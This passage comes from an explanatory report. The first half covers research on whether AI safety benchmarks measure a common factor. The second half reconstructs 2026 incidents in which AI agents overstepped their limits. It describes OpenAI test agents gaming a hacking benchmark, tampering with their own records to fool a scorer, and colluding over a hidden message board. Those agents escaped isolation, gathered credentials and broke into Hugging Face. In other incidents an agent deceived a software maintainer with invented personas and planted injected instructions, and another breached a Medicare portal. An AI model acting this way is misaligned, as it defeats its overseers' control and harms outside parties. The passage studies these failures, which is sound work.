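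Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to study the harder cases. One is a version of sandwiching, in which experts check how much a supervision method helps non-experts. Another is to give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Both still need someone who knows the answer.

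## Whether models that pass one safety test pass the others

If dishonesty, obedience to planted instructions and resistance to shutdown have a common cause, a model in which that cause is weaker should do better on tests of all three. Researchers can check this without retraining any models by giving many of them the same tests and seeing whether those that do well on one also do well on the others.

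The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which here compares the order of the models on two tests, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks the same models 1, 2, 4, 3. Two models have moved by one place each, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2. For n models, the correlation is then

1 − (6 × 2) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

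With so few models, a correlation of 0.8 can easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders agree with the first ranking at least that well, so a random order would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

### Looking for a common factor

Thirty-seven tests make 666 pairs, too many correlations to interpret one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to find a few hidden scores, called factors, that could explain all these correlations. If pupils who are good at algebra are also good at geometry, and those who are good at French are also good at Spanish, two factors might explain most of the differences in their marks. If the same pupils were good at all four subjects, one factor would be enough. A test's "loading" on a factor measures how closely the test follows that factor, and a factor's share of the variance is the proportion of the differences in pupils' marks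 that it accounts for.

Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variation. This average captures a fair amount even when the tests are unrelated. With two unrelated tests, it captures half. Researchers therefore compare the share they find with the share random numbers would give.

The best evidence for a single factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours studied under all four names, including honesty, acceptance of correction, power-seeking, sabotage and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to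 withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan.

Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that a model with an above-average score on one behaviour has about a 68% chance of an above-average score on another. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the next only 7.8%, which was no more than chance could produce. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, so a model's score on it was almost a substitute for its general score. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) had a loading of only 0.232, perhaps because nearly every model did very well on it, which left little variation to explain.

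Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with a higher general score preserve themselves less. But their scale gives a 5 for good behaviour, so the negative sign should mean that the generally better models did slightly worse on self-preservation. Their reading works only if a high score on this behaviour means more self-preservation, and then it would not be an exception to the general pattern. Either way, a correlation this small among 24 models could easily be chance. It is safest to conclude that a model's general score barely predicts how it did on the self-preservation scenarios. This matters for superintelligence control because the shutdown puzzle is about self-preservation.

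In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found much weaker agreement when they compared the company's own models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of public and internal tests. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, above the range expected from chance (−0.019 to 0.029). At that correlation, a model that is above average on one test has only about a 54% chance of being above average on another. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% for shuffled scores. Some groups of tests agreed much more closely than the average.

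A third analysis needed several factors. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety tests to 192 models and used the 134 with complete results to look for factors. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The chance that a model passes a question is

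1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question discriminates. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has an 88% chance of passing when a is 2, but only a 62% chance when a is 0.5. A failure on the first question is therefore much more informative.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

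The refusal strictness factor is strong, but it mostly measures how readily models refuse requests rather than how safe they are. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. But both had correlations of around −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first two tests and none on the third. The eight tests also include nothing about shutdown or power-seeking, so they cannot show whether those belong to the same factor as refusal.

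### Tests that share a name

We can't tell whether two kinds of safety are related unless each test measures the kind of safety it is meant to measure. Social scientists check this in two ways. Results from tests of the same thing should correlate strongly, like readings from two thermometers (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with results from tests of something else, like readings from a barometer (discriminant validity).

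Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, tests of the same safety concept often agreed weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed much better with each other, but they agreed about as well with tests of other capabilities.

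Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In BBQ, a widely used test of bias, a model might read that Maria and John go to the gym together and then have to say which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

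The tests may be good despite these weak correlations. As Desai and colleagues point out, a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. But if two tests of refusal barely correlate, a low correlation between refusal and honesty is hard to interpret, because it may depend on which tests the researchers chose.

Tests of agent safety have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four tests that developers might use to compare agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to draw conclusions about it, but 18 completed the other three.

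Those models ranked very differently on the three tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came first on AgentHarm but second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Its success on AgentHarm may not reflect good judgement, since a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe on that test. When Rodríguez and colleagues ran the same model as an agent and gave it harmful requests from AgentHarm, it refused fewer than one in ten.

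R-Judge's headline score has a different weakness. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its combined score would be

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690,

which is higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers, although the program would not have read a single record.

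Wang and colleagues also compared the agent tests with three outside measures: success at ordinary retail tasks, resistance to jailbreaks, and avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They adjusted the correlations for scores on two tests of general and scientific knowledge. After this adjustment, they found no clear link between success at the retail tasks and any of the three agent tests that had enough models. The links with the two safety measures were:

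| Agent test | What a good score means here | Link with resisting jailbreaks | Link with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Completes few harmful tasks | +0.72 | +0.13 |
| InjecAgent | Ignores planted instructions | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| R-Judge | Recognises harmless records | −0.11 | +0.37 |
| AgentDojo | Ignores planted instructions | Too few models | Too few models |

Only AgentHarm's link with jailbreaks was clearly different from zero, and its plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. That range could include zero if two models without AgentHarm results turned out to be very safe. The link is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model helps someone do harm. It does suggest that models that resist jailbreaks better in chat also tend to resist misuse better as agents, even if all of them become less cautious as agents, as the experiments with tools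 found.

The blackmail scenarios are closer to what people who work on loss of control worry about, because the model itself chooses to do harm. None of the agent tests clearly predicted how models behaved in these scenarios. But with about 20 models, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

### Capability as the common factor

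Two safety tests can agree simply because both are easier for more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues made this worry well known in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined a dozen ability tests into one capability score and measured its correlation with various safety tests. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests ethical knowledge. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

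If two safety tests each correlate at 0.8 with capability and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A company could then train a larger model, score higher on both tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

But more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67), and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measure harmful and power-seeking choices (−0.50). Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows may track capability more than tests of what it tends to do, but warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. They also proposed another definition of AI safety, as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general improvements in capability. Some popular work on scalable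 oversight would be hard to count as safety research under this definition, because it mostly used capability tests.

Capability explains part of the general factor from 2026. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between capability and the general factor was 0.72. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability accounts for about 52% of the differences in general alignment. If that holds for the other models too, the part of the general factor unrelated to capability explains about 29% of the total variance (0.48 × 60.2%). That is less than half of what the whole factor explains, but still a lot for one factor across 37 behaviours.

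The correlation between safety and capability also depends on which models are included. Among Wang and colleagues' first 21 models, more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened this to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the set grew from 21 to 41 models. Both changes could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that newer models are different.

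Another result from the same audit shows more clearly that correlations across a few models can mislead. The correlation between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 across seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

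### Why the studies disagree

The four analyses with the broadest sets of tests differ in which models they compare and in how they score them:

| Study | Models compared | Form of the tests | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24, from nine developers | Mostly conversations under pressure | One AI judge | One factor, 60.2% of variance |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI's own | Public and internal tests of many kinds | Varies by test | Average correlation of 0.107 |
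| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134, from many developers | One answer to each question | Varies by test | Three factors, 77% of variance |
| Desai and colleagues | 53, from many developers | One answer to each question | Varies by test | Weak agreement within safety concepts |

A single judge's bias can create a factor. Suppose 37 behaviours are unrelated, but the judge gives some models a bonus on everything because of their tone. If the bonus varies between models as much as their true scores on each behaviour do, every pair of behaviours will have a correlation of 0.5. One component will then explain (1 + 36 × 0.5)/37, or about 51%, of the variance. This is close to the real result, even though these imaginary models have no general disposition to behave well.

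The judge in the real study, Claude Opus 4.5, was probably not this bad. On 50 scenarios that people also scored, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. However, the judge and the people rarely cited the same faults when they marked a model down, and people may like the same tone. Having several unrelated judges score the same conversations would be a better test.

Scores on different safety tests can also rise together because of differences between developers. A company with a large safety team will probably train its models against deception, jailbreaks and sabotage, while a company with a small team may do little about any of them. These behaviours would then correlate across the two companies' models, even if each needed its own training. In Petrova and Burden's results, closed models scored 4.05 on average and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest-ranked models were all open. Jagadeesh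 and colleagues compared models from only one company, which removes most of this effect, and found much weaker agreement.

Agreement between tests also depends on their format. Desai and colleagues calculated how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they distinguished three formats, format had about twice the effect of concept. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for instance, agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with written-answer tests of refusal. When they only distinguished tests with an AI judge from all others, a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement, but a shared AI judge was a strong predictor.

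This may affect the three factors too, since they line up with how the eight tests are scored. All four tests on the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. Both tests on the contextual-harm factor look for set phrases in the answer, and both tests on the truthfulness factor use other specialised scoring programs. One of the phrase-matching tests, AdvBench, consists of plainly harmful requests, so it would seem to belong with the refusal tests. Eight tests are too few to tell how much of the pattern comes from what the tests measure and how much from how they are scored.

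Safety tests could also agree with each other more when they use longer conversations instead of single questions. A model that gives way when a user insists may fail tests of honesty, manipulation and jailbreaks for that same reason, and its answers to single questions would not reveal this. If so, part of Petrova and Burden's general factor could be firmness under pressure, which would be a real shared cause but a narrower one than alignment. This remains a guess because none of these studies presented the same scenarios both as single questions and as longer conversations.

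### Changing one behaviour and measuring the rest

Weak correlations do not rule out a shared cause either. Children who eat the same diet differ in height for other reasons, so a study of only those children would suggest that diet hardly matters, even though changing it might affect them all. Models from one company may similarly share whatever makes them behave well, and comparing them with each other would then reveal little about it.

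Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

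In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour seems to have spread from one subject to others, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the original rewards improved on seven. The model with the original rewards refused in 23.9% of its responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with only ordinary training. But it still did better than that model on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the questions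 that both answered.

This is better evidence of a shared cause than any of the correlations, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on others. But the model also improved at graduate-level science and software engineering, so greater capability may explain some of the gains. OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests, some of which are internal. The fifteen traits in the main experiment were also broad enough that training on them might have covered several causes. Even the health-only version, which used data from a single subject, could have rewarded several separate habits.

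### Systems that pass every test

Researchers can measure a correlation between tests only if models' scores differ on each one. Petrova and Burden left 27 scenarios out of their factor analysis because all 24 models scored the same on them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped questions for the same reason. These exclusions were unavoidable, but they mean that the factors can describe only failures that some current models already show. For example, if no model can yet copy itself out of a company's servers, all models may get the same result on a test of whether they would. If they do, the test can't show whether a tendency to escape is correlated with dishonesty or any other failure.

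A good score could also mean something different for more capable systems. The system in the earlier escape example behaved well until its chance of success passed one third. Before that point, it would pass tests of honesty, obedience and shutdown, and would score near the top on any general factor. In a group of such systems, the factor might mostly measure how well each one recognises a test.

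Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect a simple version of this. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on selected ones. They then looked for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 90% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour selectively. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model acted cautiously on every question, which makes it look much like a model that is really cautious.

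Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the remaining cases, raising the detection rate to at least 94%. But these models were following a simple prompt and were not trying to avoid detection. The researchers also had a record of how the models normally behaved, which they would not have for a system that had behaved strategically in every earlier test.

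## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved cheating, attempted deception, hacking and cooperation between agents, so people in each of the four fields can describe it as an example of their own problem. They would propose different remedies, and the record is detailed enough to examine which of those remedies would have prevented the break-in.

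### What happened at Hugging Face

Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

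The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

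The trouble began two months before the break-in:

- **May:** During training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
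- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it, rebuilt it, closed the routes they had used and restarted its cyber tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet by another route and set up new message boards.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and copied four private collections of code.
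- **16 to 21 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

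Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

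OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. Either motive would amount to cheating, but the two suggest different precautions. Keeping the answers off the internet would help against agents that are looking for them, but would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to find out who is checking.

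The independent account also has weaknesses, which it describes at length. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information, though they report that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

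### The alignment description: reward hacking

OpenAI calls the incident reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued a high score without doing what the test was for. Two obvious remedies are for developers to avoid setting tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, and to stop rewarding cheating during training.

The first would probably have made a large difference. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents mostly had no reason to look for help with tasks they could do.

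But this remedy is hard to apply in advance. A test of the most capable models has to include problems that no model has solved yet, and Wijk and colleagues point out that it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. OpenAI could remove clearly broken tasks, but it would still give agents some impossible tasks that looked merely difficult.

OpenAI's evidence for the second remedy, better training, comes from its review of how the research model was trained. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs behind the incident. If training taught the agents to look for a way around every obstacle, better training might have prevented the attack even with the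 impossible tasks left in. Nobody outside the company has checked this evidence, because the independent investigation did not cover training.

Stricter scoring, another common answer to reward hacking, might have made matters worse. The agents did not simply submit their flags and stop, because they expected a strict scorer. A check that agents know about and can attack also gives them a new target. At least a fifth of the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the agent's own record, and about 7% contained successful tampering, all of it in small trials. The agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

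### The agent-safety description: failed isolation and cooperation

OpenAI also describes the incident as a security failure. Agents that should have been isolated from each other shared a set of credentials and a service through which they reached each other and the internet. The remedy is to give each agent only the access it needs, block every indirect route to outside systems, and assume that any single barrier will fail.

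Complete isolation is the only one of these remedies that would have prevented the break-in whatever the agents wanted. But the people responsible had no good way of knowing whether the isolation was complete. OpenAI believed in May that its agents were isolated, and believed so again on 7 July, after closing the routes it had discovered, but only for about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff who investigated the alert in June correctly identified what the agents were doing. So better detection alone would not have been enough in June, because someone also had to regard agents exchanging messages as a reason to stop a test.

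Wijk and colleagues believe that cooperation let the group reach several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the rest information. Long-running agents recruited volunteers for these experiments. They looked for agents with little to lose, either because those agents had almost used up their budgets or because they had already seen a flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. This makes the volunteers' willingness to give up their own scores easier to reconcile with reward hacking.

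OpenAI says its models learn in training to work together through an official tool, and that this habit carried over to a channel nobody had approved. It now plans to train agents to withstand messages from sources they cannot verify, which is close to a defence against prompt injection. The incident resembled prompt injection in that agents received assignments on the board that no user or developer had written, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active before the attack joined it. But the email assistant from the first section mistook a stranger for its user, whereas many of these agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway, partly to help their "peers". Marking the messages as untrusted would not have given these agents any information they lacked.

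### The AGI-risk description: a warning about loss of control

Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, published the same week as the investigation. She thought it might be the last warning people get. On this reading, the damage at Hugging Face matters less than the fact that hundreds of agents organised an attack for days while the company running them did not know.

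The remedy is to stop after smaller incidents and find out what went wrong. If OpenAI had halted ExploitGym on 27 June, or kept it halted after 5 July until somebody understood the message board, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. The halt would only have delayed a test. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and a company that stopped for every strange alert would have to stop often.

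Whether anyone lost control depends on the definition. The agents fit Carlsmith's description of AI that has "gone rogue", since they gathered access and credentials that neither their users nor their designers wanted them to have. They did not come close to what he calls loss of control, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. It is less clear whether they met the EU code's lower standard, that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI was not meaningfully directing the agents, but responders began stopping the runs within six hours of receiving the alert on 19 July. Before the alert, they could have stopped the agents but did not know they needed to.

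The incident also offers some support for instrumental convergence, because hundreds of agents with different tasks all sought the same means: internet access, credentials and control of other machines. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and they were reading the same board, which weakens this evidence. Staying switched on, the other means that the theory emphasises, hardly features in the account. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments for the group. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some of them reported the loss to the board or waited for the service to come back.

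### The superintelligence description: a preview of systems people cannot contain

This description is the hardest to attribute to anyone in particular. The closest statement is OpenAI's advice that other companies should not assume any single control is fully robust and should expect models to attack the controls themselves. Agents had done something similar. By 19 July, they had gained access to hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

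The agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about, and they found more such flaws after OpenAI closed the first ones. Someone who works on superintelligence control would argue that if barriers already fail against these agents, they are a poor plan for a system much more capable than its builders. The remedy would then be either to build a system that does not try to get out, such as a corrigible one, or not to build the system.

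A corrigible agent would have stayed within its instructions, so corrigibility would have prevented the attack if anyone had known how to build such an agent. Researchers disagree about whether anyone does, as the puzzle about the shutdown button showed. Not building the research model would also have prevented most of what happened, but that is true of any machine involved in an accident.

As a preview, the incident is also encouraging in some respects. The agents spent days trying to defeat a scorer that did not exist, and they had not found a general way to fool it by the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. People noticed traces of their activity on at least four occasions, and Hugging Face's defenders shut them out. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a break concerns systems against which people get only one try. OpenAI could still recover from failures with these agents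 because it got several tries, though it wasted some of them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan draws on at least three of the four descriptions. The evidence that each part would have helped is uneven:

| Change | Description it mainly answers | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer network routes and several independent barriers | Failed isolation | It closes the kind of route the agents used, but an earlier repair failed within two days |
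| Monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions in training and tests | Failed isolation and reward hacking | OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Training against cheating, unauthorised access and unsafe cooperation | Reward hacking | Cheating and probing rose during the earlier training, which suggests a cause but does not test the fix |
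| Clearer authority to halt tests, and a pause if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Warning about loss of control | Stopping on 27 June or staying stopped after 5 July would have prevented the break-in |

The monitor comes closest to a shared remedy, since it checks for deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards together. It depends on agents continuing to write down their plans. The agents at Hugging Face were very open in their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. More capable agents might be less open if they expected people to read their reasoning.

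OpenAI also tested the safeguards it uses in its products. When a model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in OpenAI's coding product, its tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is the clearest experimental result in either account, although OpenAI calls it preliminary. It is consistent with the earlier experiments on chat and tools, in which a model's caution also depended on its setting.

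A hundredfold reduction is less protection for a large group than for a single agent. Suppose that OpenAI runs 10,000 agents, that each independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and that one success is enough because the finder tells the others. The chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99%. Dividing each agent's chance by 100 lowers the group's chance to about 10%. That is a big improvement, but ten such tests would still carry a risk of about 63%. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, so a remedy that is good enough for one assistant on one person's computer may not be good enough for a research laboratory.

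Some safeguards can also interfere with others. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish the people investigating the break-in from attackers, so Hugging Face analysed its logs with an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble at OpenAI until the company switched the filters off for them. A filter that blocks discussion of attacks is a reasonable defence against misuse, but here it slowed the response to a different kind of failure.

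OpenAI supplied nearly all of the evidence in the table. The independent investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company did not cover its safeguards or planned fixes. The outside auditors proposed in the White House accord could in principle check what the investigators did not.

### Two more cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, to compare a new network with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

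In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them, which made it the attacker in a case of prompt injection. Lin and colleagues' distinction between accidents and attacks does not obviously cover an AI attacker. The institute found no resulting harm and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

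The other case happened earlier but became public later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme, where it saw non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes what it saw as aggregate statistics and internal file names.

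The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while his deputy called the impact relatively minor. Both were right, but the slow response may be the more worrying part of the incident. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not write to the Australian agency until 10 September. It wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts.

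When the UK report came out, Willison (2026) introduced it with the words "It happened again." The three cases do have something in common, but they differ on most of the features that the four descriptions pick out:

| Feature | Hugging Face | UK institute | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was trying to complete its task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task was impossible, or seemed so | Often | In some of the runs | The agent had met refusals |
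| Agent escaped from isolation | Yes | No, internet access was deliberate | No, the task was online research |
| Agents cooperated | About 1,200 | A few, through public messages | Not reported |
| Deception | Aimed at an automated scorer | Aimed at real people | Not reported |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face | The institute's security team | OpenAI, in a later review |

In all three incidents, an agent kept going when the intended route was blocked or difficult. This part of the alignment description applies best across the incidents, though only the Hugging Face agents are known to have been seeking a scorer. Escape from isolation was a major part of the Hugging Face incident, but it did not occur in the other two because those agents already had internet access. For the same reason, OpenAI's stronger barriers would not have protected Medicare unless they also restricted what an agent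 may do on a website it is allowed to visit.

The incidents also cast doubt on two simple fixes. One is to make every task solvable. In a number of the UK runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed. The other fix is to tell agents what they must not do. The UK agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, so such an instruction might have helped. But the ExploitGym agents had an explicit rule about which weakness they could use, and they put enormous effort into getting around it.

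### How often, and from how many causes

Hugging Face announced the break-in and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, mentioned by the legal news service Out-Law, that this was a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models are. The UK institute also had no commercial reason for such a stunt, because it has no model to sell.

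The cases show that failures named by different fields can occur together, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The UK report comes closest to giving a rate because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but they were not, since one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI adds that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The rate could be far lower in ordinary products, where filters are on and tasks are easier.

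OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A handful of known cases among so many runs could mean that such behaviour is extremely rare, or that the review found only the obvious ones.

People hear about incidents like the Hugging Face case only when an agent cheats and its isolation also fails, so such reports can't show that the two tend to go together. Suppose that in 10,000 tests, agents try to cheat in 1,000 and the isolation has a serious gap in 1,000, with no connection between the two. About 100 tests would have both, and those are the ones in which an agent gets out, breaks into another company and makes the news. Every reported incident would then combine cheating with failed isolation, even though neither made the other more likely.

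The same problem affects any claim about a single cause. In all three cases, the agents worked on hard tasks with fewer safeguards than usual, and most of the behaviour came from unusually persistent models. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's research model come from different companies, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described the UK incident as separate from its own. Something peculiar to one company's training is therefore unlikely to explain everything. A general habit of getting around obstacles, learned because training rewards success, would explain much of the behaviour, but so would several separate weaknesses that appear together whenever a capable model is given a nearly impossible task and an internet connection.

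Researchers could tell these apart by rerunning the tests and changing one thing at a time, for example by making the tasks solvable, removing the message board or starting from a version of the model saved before it learned to cheat. METR has asked for investigations along these lines. Its questions, as listed by The Decoder, include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. The obvious experiment for the Hugging Face attack requires the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. The independent investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

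## What publication records show about the research communities

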